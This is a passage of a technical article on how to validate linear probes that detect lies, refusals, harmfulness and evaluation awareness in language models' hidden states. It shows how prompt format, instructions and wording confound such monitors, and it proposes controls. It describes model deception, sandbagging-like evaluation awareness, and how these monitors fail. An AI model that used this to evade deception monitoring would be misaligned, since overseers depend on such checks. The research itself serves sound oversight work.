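| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

This is partly because the sampling variance of a mean difference is proportional to $1/n_1+1/n_0$. With 5 positives, going from 5 negatives to 1,750 cuts this sum from 0.4 to about 0.2. More negatives can't bring it below 0.2, because the positives alone contribute that much. Fisher's method might gain more from the extra negatives, since they could also improve the covariance estimate, provided that the covariance is similar for the rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test this and name linear discriminant analysis as future work.

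They also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing them 10- or 20-fold made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so their effective number was smaller than their count.

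The gains from extra negatives did not clearly carry over to other data. For probes trained on emails with 1 to 10 positives, extra negatives raised AUROC on spam text messages by 0.012 but lowered TPR by 0.031. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for current models and that they probed only one layer per model. They also kept only examples where the model's belief was correct, which probably makes the task easier. The five best probes are also a selected group, and a developer with three positives could not reliably identify them.

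The developer would also lack a comparable test set. Tyagi and Heimersheim evaluated every probe on a set with as many positives as negatives, so they had many more positives than they used for training. If a developer has ten confirmed lies, trains a probe on five and catches all five others at a threshold fixed in advance, the 95% lower bound on the true positive rate is only 55%.

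## How surface features of the prompts enter the classifier

A larger test set makes the AUROC estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for other differences between the two classes besides the behaviour. Suppose every prompt that led to a lie contains a role-play instruction and no other prompt does. A probe that detects only the instruction will get a high AUROC on any number of held-out examples, because the instruction separates the classes in the test set just as it does in the training set.

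These differences can affect the probe because a token's hidden state can depend on all the text before it. Even if the researcher uses only the last token's hidden state, a name or an instruction hundreds of tokens earlier can shift it. Hidden states often have thousands of coordinates, so a linear classifier can often find a direction that detects the shift.

### Why Fisher's ratio rewards a fixed template

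Features related to behaviour may vary a lot within a class, since the examples cover different topics and the lies themselves differ. A template that is identical in every example of a class shifts the hidden states in almost the same way each time, so Fisher's method can give that shift a large weight even if it is small.

For example, suppose the hidden states contain two independent features. The behaviour feature has a gap of 1 between the class means and a variance of 1 within each class. The format feature has a gap of only 0.5, but its variance is 0.01. Dividing each gap by its variance gives Fisher weights of 1 and 50. The class means of the resulting score differ by $1 + 50\times0.5 = 26$, and its variance within a class is $1 + 50^2\times0.01 = 26$. Therefore

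$$d' = \frac{26}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 5.1, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5.1}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.9998.$$

Now take test data in which half the examples of each class have each format. Changing the format moves the score by 25, while changing the behaviour moves it by 1. Among examples with the same format, the score has a standard deviation of 5.1, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 7.2. A random pair of one positive and one negative falls into one of three cases:

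| Formats in the pair | Share of pairs | Gap in score | Probability that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format | 1/2 | 1 | 0.555 |
| Each has the format of its class in training | 1/4 | 26 | 0.9998 |
| Each has the other class's format | 1/4 | −24 | 0.0004 |

The weighted average is 0.53. The behaviour feature alone would give $\Phi(1/\sqrt2) = 0.76$ on either dataset, but the classifier put almost no weight on it.

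Other linear classifiers rely on the format to different degrees:

| Classifier | Weight on format (behaviour = 1) | AUROC, format matches label | AUROC, format unrelated to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour feature alone | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fisher with a ridge of $\lambda=\tau$ | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Mean difference after standardising | 8.6 | 0.998 | 0.61 |
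| Fisher | 50 | 0.9998 | 0.53 |

Choosing between these classifiers by held-out AUROC on data with the flaw would select the one that performs worst on data without it. The mean-difference classifier does well here only because the format gap is small. With a format gap of 5, its AUROC on the second kind of data would fall to 0.62.

The problem can get worse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because Fisher's method with almost no ridge regularization then uses only directions in which the training examples don't vary within a class. A constant difference between two templates lies entirely in those directions.

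A few exceptions in the training data can make the classifier rely much less on format. If 10% of the examples in each class have the other class's format, the format gap falls to 0.4 and the within-class variance of format rises to 0.0325. This reduces the Fisher weight on format from 50 to 12.

### Prompts from different datasets

Many studies of harmful requests take the two classes from different datasets, often AdvBench for the harmful prompts and Alpaca for the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only the final punctuation mark separated these two with an AUROC above 0.99. A researcher who takes hidden states from the last token of the bare prompt is therefore taking them from a full stop in one class and a word in the other. A chat template gives all prompts the same last token, but attention can still carry information about the punctuation to that token.

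Llorente-Saguer reports that all the AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts do, but the public copies show the opposite pattern. AdvBench prompts such as "Develop a website that allows users to cheat on exams" have no final punctuation, while about three quarters of the first 70 or so instructions in *alpaca cleaned* end in a full stop or a question mark. At those proportions, punctuation alone would give an AUROC of about 0.88. Llorente-Saguer may have used other copies or processed them differently. In either case, the classifier can use the difference, and stripping the punctuation removes it.

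In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on last-layer hidden states to separate malicious from harmless prompts, drawing the two classes from different datasets. The SVMs were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

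To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless.

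Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. This is well supported for the probes they trained, although GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have resembled Alpaca's instructions, which a language model wrote. The hidden states could still contain information about harm. The training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones, so the probes could separate the two classes by phrasing alone.

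The choice of threshold may also have contributed to the false positives in Wang and colleagues' study. Their probes falsely flagged 40 to 80% of the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, whereas Llorente-Saguer's Soft-AUC directions ranked harmful prompts above XSTest prompts with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. A threshold that suits Alpaca may be too low for XSTest even when the ranking is good. The two studies also used different layers and models, and only Llorente-Saguer reports removing the punctuation.

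Comparing several categories of harm with the same harmless dataset can also make their directions more similar. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fits 55 probes for different kinds of harm, each with 10 prompts from one harmful dataset and 10 from Alpaca. Any constant difference between the two datasets affects all 55 probes. If the component from this difference were as long as the component specific to each category, and all these components were perpendicular to each other, two mean-difference directions would still have a cosine of 0.5. Similar directions are therefore weak evidence of a general representation of harm.

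### Benchmark format and length

Researchers also use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares mean-difference directions for evaluation awareness with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. But tests have other recognisable features, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question.

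Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with real users' messages, here from ShareGPT. Devbunova added ShareGPT messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening turns of MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual conversation. The probes were logistic regressions on last-token hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that they classified as evaluation at one layer:

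| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual openings | ShareGPT | ShareGPT rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe's output tracks the prompt's format almost perfectly. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, without a benchmark layout, barely changed that output, so the probe was not responding to formality.

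Devbunova takes the second row as a sign that a probe can learn the evaluation context once format no longer predicts the label. But the second probe may instead have learned what ShareGPT users ask about, because all the deployment prompts in its training set come from ShareGPT, in original or rewritten form, and none of the evaluation prompts do. The 100% result is also suspiciously good, since a MuTual opening doesn't obviously look like a test. What users ask about doesn't explain the first row, because the rewritten prompts kept their users' requests and the probe's classification still changed.

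Prompt length also often differs between sources. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova sampled the messages to match the lengths before training, so the main result doesn't depend on length.

Pooling over tokens can make length especially easy for the classifier to pick up. A maximum over more tokens tends to be larger, even if the extra tokens carry no relevant information. For independent standard normal values, the expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 tokens and 2.5 for 100. This also affects probes that pool over the response. Refusals are often much shorter than full answers, so a refusal probe may partly measure response length.

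### Names and instructions that give away the label

Sometimes a single word determines the label. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly in prompts containing the name "Alice", but in prompts containing "Bob" to treat a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high, such as 3 + 29 = 42. Detectors fitted only to Alice's easy sums could distinguish Bob's hard sums from Alice's, with an AUROC above 0.99 in the best cases.

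EleutherAI, where both authors worked, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score on this task just by identifying the name in the prompt. Its researchers replaced the two names with two groups of names. They fitted the detectors on prompts containing four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts containing twelve new names from each group. A detector can't tell from the text alone which of the new names go with the errors, although the fine-tuned model has learned this. The original method did significantly worse on this version. The best detector that examined one example at a time had an average AUROC of 0.87 across the datasets.

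Mallen and Belrose also tested whether probes trained on Alice's easy sums could predict the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.81, and Fisher's method had 0.73. A covariance correction that favours features peculiar to Alice's prompts would produce this ranking. Estimation error might too, since they fitted the probes on 4,096 examples and several of their models have hidden states with 4,096 dimensions.

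Instructions to lie are a more common source of the same problem. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A logistic regression trained on one subject and tested on another separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six combinations, which shows that it wasn't relying on the subject matter. But every lie followed a prompt beginning "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A classifier that detected only the game prompt would get the same scores. Nyoma acknowledges this and suggests training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another.

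Nyoma also measured how far the hidden states spread over many directions, and found higher values for lies. To check whether longer prompts caused this, Nyoma added repetitions of "Note:" to the honest prompts until the lengths matched, and the measure still separated the two classes perfectly. This is reasonable evidence against length as the cause. A linear probe, however, could use the padding itself to tell the classes apart, because only the honest prompts would contain it.

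Leaving the instruction out of the pooled tokens, as Bajwa and Poesio did, doesn't solve the problem either, because attention carries information from the instruction into the hidden states of later tokens. That information could represent a plan to deceive or just be a trace of the word "deceptive".

### Wording, meaning and disposition

A probe that separates conversations with an honest instruction from those with a deceptive one could be reading three different things: the wording of the prompt, the model's grasp of what the prompt means, or its disposition to act in a certain way. Consider one pair of prompts:

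- "You are an honest assistant. What is the capital of Australia?"
- "You are a deceptive assistant. What is the capital of Australia?"

Suppose the model answers "Canberra" to the first and "Sydney" to the second. Let $W$ be 1 if the word "deceptive" is present, $M$ be 1 if the model represents a request to deceive, and $D$ be 1 if it is about to give a false answer. If these contribute to the probe's score with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the score is

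$$s = aW + bM + cD.$$

All three variables are 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, so the scores differ by $a+b+c$. A probe that uses only the word separates the pair as well as one that uses only the disposition. Adding a thousand pairs with other questions but the same two instructions doesn't help, because the variables still change together. Fisher's method then favours the variable that varies least within a class, which is probably the wording.

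The three can come apart in other prompts:

| Instruction | Answer | "Deceptive" present ($W$) | Request to deceive ($M$) | False answer ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a deceptive assistant." | Canberra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Make the user believe the wrong city." | Sydney | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Never act like a deceptive assistant." | Canberra | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row needs a label based on what the model did, because the prompt is unchanged. The other two rows need more varied prompts.

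A probe can rely partly on a prompt's wording and partly on other information. *Structured but Silent* (2026) fits probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, compared with 83 to 86% for three text-only classifiers. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60%, and that of the text-only classifiers fell to between 36 and 39%. The probe therefore depended on wording, but less than the text-only classifiers did.

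In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used cases in which an instruction's meaning and the model's behaviour did not match: harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They computed the mean hidden states of harmful instructions that the model refused and of harmless ones that it accepted, then used cosine similarity to check which mean was closer to the hidden states of the mismatched cases. They did this in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

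At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful instructions mostly closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, just before the response, they grouped by whether the model refused. Only the template's closing tokens separate these two positions. Removing those tokens also reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests, for example from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B.

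The grouping by refusal is hard to attribute to the source of the prompts, because prompts of the same kind fell into different groups depending on whether the model refused them. It is less clear that the grouping by harmfulness reflects meaning, because the accepted and refused harmful instructions come from the same collections and may also share wording. However, the refused harmless prompts from XSTest fell closer to the harmless instructions from Alpaca despite containing alarming words, which suggests that meaning plays a part.

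Llorente-Saguer's results also distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In the "abliterated" models, which have lost the direction that produces refusals, the AUROC for detecting harmful requests stayed within 0.003 of its value in the unmodified chat models, so the probe did not need the disposition to refuse. However, abliteration leaves the wording of the prompts unchanged, so the probe may still be classifying prompts by their wording rather than their meaning.

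### Before, during and after the response

A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, can use the prompt's wording, the model's understanding of the prompt, and whatever the model has already computed about its reply. If the model samples its answers, the same prompt can lead to both lies and honest answers. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical for all of them, so the probe's AUROC among answers to one prompt is exactly 0.5. Any higher AUROC over the whole dataset must come from differences between prompts.

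*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much the label matters for such probes. One label was whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff. The probe predicted this with 98% accuracy, but text features alone reached 94 to 95%, mainly from the year in the question. Another label was whether the model refused to answer or made something up. The year could help here too, because all the refusals occurred on questions about events after the cutoff. Among those questions alone, the probe still beat a word-frequency classifier by 9.6 percentage points. This is better evidence that the hidden state contains information about the model's decision, although some of the advantage may come from the hidden state representing the question better than word frequencies do.

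During the response, each hidden state can also reflect the words the model has already written. These words may reveal a disposition that was not settled at the end of the prompt, but they may also contain the label. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A probe that read the response after that phrase could predict the label perfectly by recognising the words that define it. The same applies to a reply supplied by the researcher.

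Applying a probe to later hidden states does not always improve its predictions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will emit a particular marker in its output. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four benchmarks when applied to the hidden state just before the model's written reasoning. Deeper into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks. On a third, BBH, one probe reached 0.86 just after the response began. Directions computed from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, and one scored 0.93 on BBH but below chance on WildChat, a set of real conversations.

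The last hidden state after the response can reflect both the prompt and the whole answer. It is a reasonable place to detect a lie that has already been told, but a probe there may do no more than a text classifier run on the transcript. The pooling rule also affects which direction the probe finds. Llorente-Saguer compared maximum pooling over the prompt with the last token of the chat template, using the same prompts and chat models. Both gave average AUROCs of about 0.99, but their directions were about 73 degrees apart.

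## Controls that separate the model's state from the text of the prompt

A hidden state is a deterministic function of the model's weights and the tokens up to its position. If $Y$ is the behaviour label, $x$ the text up to that position and $h$ the hidden state, then

$$I(Y;h)\le I(Y;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. So a hidden state contains nothing about the behaviour that isn't already in the text. A probe can beat a text classifier only because the model has computed something that the text classifier can't compute, such as whether a claim is true or how the model itself will reply. The controls in this section test how much of a probe's score a simpler method could reproduce.

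### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline uses the same labels and folds as the probe, but none of the hidden states of the model under study. It should get all the text that could have influenced the hidden state the probe reads. That includes the system instruction and, for a probe partway through the reply, the reply so far. The baseline should also get as much tuning as the probe, since choosing a probe from 32 layers gives it an advantage over a classifier fitted once.

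| Baseline | Information it uses | What could still explain a probe's lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| Length and punctuation counts | A handful of numbers | Particular words |
| Word and character n-grams (counts of short sequences) | Wording | Synonyms, longer-range word order, meaning |
| Average of the model's own input embeddings | Wording, with similar words close together | Word order and context |
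| Sentence embeddings from a separate encoder | General meaning | Knowledge or detail that the encoder lacks |
| Hidden states of another model | Most of what a comparable model computes from the text | A state specific to the model under study, or simply a better model |

The last and most demanding baseline uses the hidden states of another model of similar size, which can represent the prompt's meaning about as well but doesn't have the weights that determine how the first model replies. If these hidden states predict the first model's lies equally well, the probe has probably found something about the situation that any competent reader could find. This baseline can be too strict, because two models with similar training tend to lie in the same situations.

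### Counting only the margin

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe gets credit only for its margin over the strongest of four text baselines. The first counts words and word pairs. The second uses eight numbers, including the question's length, its commas and any year it mentions. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds the question's category: well known, obscure, or about events after the training cutoff. For Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 784 factual questions, the accuracies were:

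| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the commoner class | Strongest text baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or made something up | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Answered correctly | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Answered correctly, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

In the last row, a classifier given only the eight numbers did at least as well as the probe. Without the text baselines, the probe would look successful because it beats guessing by almost 14 points.

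In predicting refusals, the probes beat the text baseline by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but by only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between folds. Part of this contrast comes from using accuracy. Llama refused so often that the text baseline was right 93.6% of the time, so no probe could have gained more than 6.4 points. The probes removed 50% of the baseline's errors for Gemma, 41% for Qwen and 34% for Llama. On two other question sets, with equal numbers of refusals and other answers, Llama's margins were 18.4 and 25.4 points. Comparing AUROCs would have avoided the dependence on class frequencies, although margins would still be small where the baseline's AUROC was close to 1.

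The refusal result for Qwen has some weaknesses. The questions came from 21 files of templated items, and questions from the same file could land in different folds, so near-duplicates could help both the probe and the baselines. Qwen also graded its own answers. When a stricter grader with web access relabelled them, the probe's margin over word counts fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. None of the four baselines represents a question's meaning in any depth, so a sentence encoder or another model might have closed more of the gap.

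### When word counts do as well as the probe

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether hidden states distinguish human-written German texts from AI-generated ones. The hardest of the three collections had 300 chat messages, each cut to its first 25 words so that the probes couldn't use word count to tell them apart. Each human message stayed in the same fold as the AI messages derived from it. The probes used the hidden state of the last prompt token at two thirds of the model's depth, in models from six families.

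Laubrock compared the probes with classifiers that used word n-grams, character n-grams, 14 surface statistics or the average input embedding. On the chat messages, word n-grams had an AUROC of 0.89 and input embeddings 0.85, while the probes had a median of 0.83, ranging from 0.75 to 0.90 across models. On newspaper segments and textbook summaries, word n-grams reached at least 0.99. The text alone is enough for this task, and dozens of layers of processing gave no visible advantage.

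The probe and the word counts can perform equally well while relying on different cues. Combining their scores on the chat messages would raise the AUROC to about 0.94 if the scores were independent within each class, but would leave it near 0.89 if the probe's score repeated what the word counts already contain. A researcher can therefore fit a second classifier to the two scores and check whether it beats the word counts alone on held-out data. The scores used to fit this classifier must come from examples that weren't used to fit the probe or the word-count model, or the more overfitted method will get too much weight.

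A probe may detect more than surface features even if combining it with a text baseline doesn't improve classification. If every lie in the dataset follows a role-play instruction, the instruction predicts the lie perfectly, and so does the model's plan to lie, if it has one. When the text baseline classifies every example correctly, the dataset can't distinguish these two explanations, and researchers need different prompts rather than a better classifier.

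### Misleading wording

One control is to write prompts in which the obvious cue points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* does this for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request changes anything, as a booking does. One prompt states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory lookup, but the request needs no outside information. GPT-5 wrote the candidate prompts, and the researchers kept 220 that passed checks by a second model, which assigned labels without seeing the intended ones.

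The earlier comparison counted a request as correct only if all three labels were right. The table gives accuracy on the property that each request was designed to disguise, for probes on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Property | Requests | Word counts | Best of three text baselines | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 77 | 61.0% | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Needs processing | 70 | 44.3% | 55.7% | 67.1% |
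| Changes something | 73 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 97.3% |

The probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 points. Their leads over the best baseline for each property (word counts, longer n-grams or the sentence encoder E5) are 8, 11 and 18 points, or 6, 8 and 13 requests. The 13-request lead is convincing, but the 6-request lead could be due to chance. For example, if only the probe was right on 16 requests and only the baseline was right on 10, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

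The test set also puts word counts at a special disadvantage, because its wording was chosen to mislead classifiers that use them. A score of 44% on a yes-or-no property is roughly what one would expect from a classifier that follows misleading words. A probe that relied on some other aspect of style that GPT-5 didn't disguise would score higher without representing the property itself.

### Why a lead doesn't establish a disposition

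The labels in *Structured but Silent* describe the request, and they would be the same if no model ever answered it. The probes' lead over the baselines therefore shows only that the hidden states contain more about the request's meaning than the baselines could extract, and it can't be evidence of a disposition to act. The other models in the study support this reading. When all three labels had to be correct, probes on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral got 58 to 62% of the misleading requests right, compared with 60% for Llama, so the result didn't depend on anything specific to Llama.

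Laubrock provides an even clearer counterexample, using negated statements about geography such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A classifier can't work out from word counts which country an unfamiliar city is in, yet probes separated true from false statements perfectly in the untuned base model of all six families. When asked whether each statement was true, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B ranked them mostly the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.27, so the probe's score would have been a poor guide to that model's answers.

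Even when the label describes behaviour, the probe may detect something shallower than the behaviour's name suggests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The refusal probe used the final layer, which is one linear step from the next-word probabilities, and the ten words its direction favoured most were all forms of "as". The probe therefore predicts the opening word of the model's reply, which is real but limited information about its behaviour. The model's own next-token probabilities would be a good additional baseline, because the probe is unnecessary if they predict refusals equally well.

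### Shuffled labels

Researchers estimate the score a procedure would produce by chance by shuffling the labels and repeating every step, including the choice of layer. If the AUROC with the real labels is higher than the AUROC from each of 199 shuffles, the p-value is 1/200.

The way labels are shuffled has to match how the examples are grouped. Laubrock shuffled labels among texts derived from the same original, which kept the number of AI texts in each group the same, and the mean AUROC fell to 0.50. If all examples from a template share a label, shuffling within templates changes nothing, so the researcher has to shuffle labels across whole templates.

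This test can also show how large a margin must be to count as evidence. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the best layer still beat word counts with shuffled labels, by 0.6 points on average and by more than 1.3 points in one shuffle in twenty. Llama's 0.9-point margin for predicting correct answers on balanced samples of the 784 questions is therefore not evidence that its hidden states predict better than word counts.

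Shuffling the labels does not detect confounds, because it breaks the label's link to the prompt's format as well as its link to the behaviour. For example, if a full stop at the end of the prompt almost perfectly predicts the label, a probe that detects only the full stop could score 0.99 with the real labels and 0.5 with shuffled ones, and so pass the test.

Shuffling labels within each format is more informative than shuffling them across the whole dataset. Each format keeps its share of positives, so a classifier can still use the format to predict the shuffled labels. If format alone gives an AUROC of 0.85, the shuffled labels will give scores around 0.85, and the score on the real labels must be higher. When format and label coincide completely, shuffling changes no labels and the p-value is 1, which is correct because such data can't separate the effect of format from that of the label.

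### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might learn a task instead of finding information already in the model's representations. They gave every word a fixed random tag, which a probe could predict only by memorising it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

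A control task differs from shuffled labels because its labels follow a random but consistent rule, which a probe can learn. For behaviour probes, the repeated unit is usually a template. If a study assigns each of its ten templates an arbitrary label, a linear classifier with thousands of weights can usually fit those labels. The classifier will then probably score near 1 on the control task for new prompts from the same templates, so selectivity is close to zero however real the behaviour is. A grouped split already prevents the memorisation that the control task detects, because every test template is new. Neither the control task nor a grouped split deals with a surface feature that appears in every positive example, including those from new templates.

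Another control is to run the same prompts through a network with the same architecture but random weights, then fit the same probe. Random layers still pass information about earlier tokens to later ones. If their attention is nearly uniform, as it often is with small random weights, the last hidden state contains something like a random projection of the average embedding, so the control resembles a word-count baseline. If the probe is as accurate on the untrained network as on the trained one, that weakens any claim about what the model learned. But the trained network can easily do better for other reasons, because training also improves its representation of topic, tone and format.

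### Crossing format with behaviour

In a crossed design, every format occurs equally often with every behaviour. The difference between class means then contains no format component, apart from sampling error. Format effects instead add to the variation within each class, so Fisher's method gives less weight to directions that format affects. In the earlier example, where a nearly constant format difference had 50 times the weight of the behaviour, full crossing would reduce the weight on format to zero.

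The domain-specific requests in *Structured but Silent* are matched by topic across labels. They form 210 families of eight, with one request for each combination of three binary properties, and the requests in a family share a domain and a broad scenario. A classifier can't infer the label from a topic such as travel, because travel occurs with all eight labels. However, half the training data came from existing benchmarks, where some labels are associated with particular sources.

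Researchers can easily cross properties of the text because they write it, but crossing instructions with behaviour is harder because the model determines the reply. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) crossed two parts of an instruction, telling models to answer either correctly or falsely, and either plainly or persuasively. The paper studied the confidence that models report rather than their hidden states, but its counts illustrate the difficulty. On 100 ethical dilemmas, a neutral instruction produced at most about one deceptive answer per model, so there are almost no examples of uninstructed deception to compare with instructed deception.

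Another benchmark, DeceptionBench, puts the model under pressure to mislead. With the neutral instruction, Qwen3-32B deceived in 47% of about 300 scenarios, so a researcher can compare deceptive and honest answers given under the same instruction. With a plain request for a false answer, it deceived in 98%, which leaves only about six honest answers, too few for a test.

Holding the instruction constant may greatly affect the score. Asad and colleagues used a model's low self-reported chance of being correct to detect deception, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the deception was requested but at most 0.89 when it was not. The instruction itself may have contributed to the higher figure, although they measured the two kinds of deception on different benchmarks. Even under one instruction, the deceptive and honest answers come from different scenarios, so a probe could still learn which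 scenarios provoke deception.

A crossed design controls only the features that the researcher thought to cross. Computing the AUROC separately for each format can reveal a format in which the probe fails despite a high overall AUROC.

### Sampling the same prompt repeatedly

Sampling many replies to one prompt removes all differences between scenarios. If some replies are lies and others are honest, the prompt can't explain the difference. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is also the same for every reply, so the probe has to use hidden states from the reply.

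The score should compare replies only with other replies to the same prompt:

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_p C_p}{\sum_p n_{1p}\,n_{0p}}.$$

Here $n_{1p}$ and $n_{0p}$ are the numbers of lies and honest replies to prompt $p$, and $C_p$ is the number of pairs in which the lie scores higher. Fisher's method needs a similar change. The mean difference becomes the average, over prompts, of the difference between the lie mean and the honest mean for the same prompt. The covariance is computed from deviations around those two means within each prompt.

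Prompts that always produce the same behaviour contribute no pairs. If a prompt leads to a lie with probability $q$, the chance that $k$ replies include both behaviours is $1-q^k-(1-q)^k$. With 20 replies, this chance is 88% for $q=0.1$ but only 18% for $q=0.01$, so the design suits behaviour that is neither very rare nor nearly certain.

However, the replies differ in their text. Two samples from the same prompt have identical hidden states until their first different token, and every later difference follows from the tokens already sampled. One reply might begin "Good news" and another "Unfortunately", and those words alone may be enough to predict the lie. The text baseline must therefore include the reply up to the probed token. A probe that beats this baseline has used the model's processing of those words together with the prompt, which is about as close as a probe can get to isolating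 a disposition.

### Removing a known confound

If the data already exist and one class has longer prompts, a researcher can try to remove prompt length from the hidden states. One method regresses each coordinate on length and keeps the residuals. Another finds a unit vector $u$ that predicts length and replaces each hidden state $h$ with $h-(u\cdot h)u$. Researchers have to fit either correction on the training folds alone.

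Regression can remove the behaviour as well. Let the behaviour $y$ and the confound $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with equal frequency and correlation $\rho$, and suppose that

$$h=\beta y+\gamma c+\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are their effects and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Regressing $h$ on $c$ alone gives the coefficient $\gamma+\rho\beta$, because $c$ gets credit for the part of $y$ that it predicts. The residual is $\beta(y-\rho c)+\varepsilon$. Take one coordinate with $\beta=1$, noise variance 1 and no effect of the confound at all, so $\gamma=0$. The behaviour's AUROC is 0.92 before the correction. With $\rho=0.8$, which means that $y$ and $c$ agree in 90% of examples, it falls to 0.67 afterwards. Including both $y$ and $c$ in the regression and subtracting only $\gamma c$ avoids this. But the estimate of $\gamma$ then depends on the 10% of examples in which they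 disagree, and if there are none, it is impossible.

A fall in AUROC after projection is also ambiguous, because the deleted direction may only have helped to cancel noise. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, deleting the second coordinate lowers the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.76, even though that coordinate alone does not predict the label.

Removal may also be incomplete, so an unchanged AUROC doesn't show that the probe is independent of the confound. A linear regression on length doesn't fully capture an effect that levels off for long prompts. A direction estimated from 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions is noisy, so removing it leaves part of the confound in new data. Removing length also leaves differences in wording. When there are enough examples, matching positives and negatives on the confound and computing the AUROC on the matched set is usually better, because it requires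 no assumption about how the confound affects the hidden states.

### A protocol for 40 scenarios

In a hypothetical study, an assistant has to report on a project. The prompt states that the project has missed a deadline and that its manager hopes for good news, but contains no instruction to lie. The researchers write 40 scenarios of this kind, each in two layouts (email and chat) and with two phrasings of the manager's hopes, which makes 160 prompts. They sample 20 replies to each prompt, or 3,200 in all.

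They apply the probe after the first 15 tokens of the reply and drop replies that have stated the project's status by then. They claim that, in new scenarios, the hidden state at that point helps predict whether the reply will contain a lie, beyond what the text so far reveals.

The researchers write down the claim and the stopping rules before fitting anything. Each step can only lead them to reject the claim, so adding steps makes them more likely to reject a true claim but not more likely to accept a false one.

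1. **Label the replies.** A judge model reads each complete reply, and two people check 200 of its labels without seeing any probe scores. The claim ends if the people often disagree with the judge, if fewer than 20 scenarios contain both lies and honest replies, or if lies occur in only one layout.

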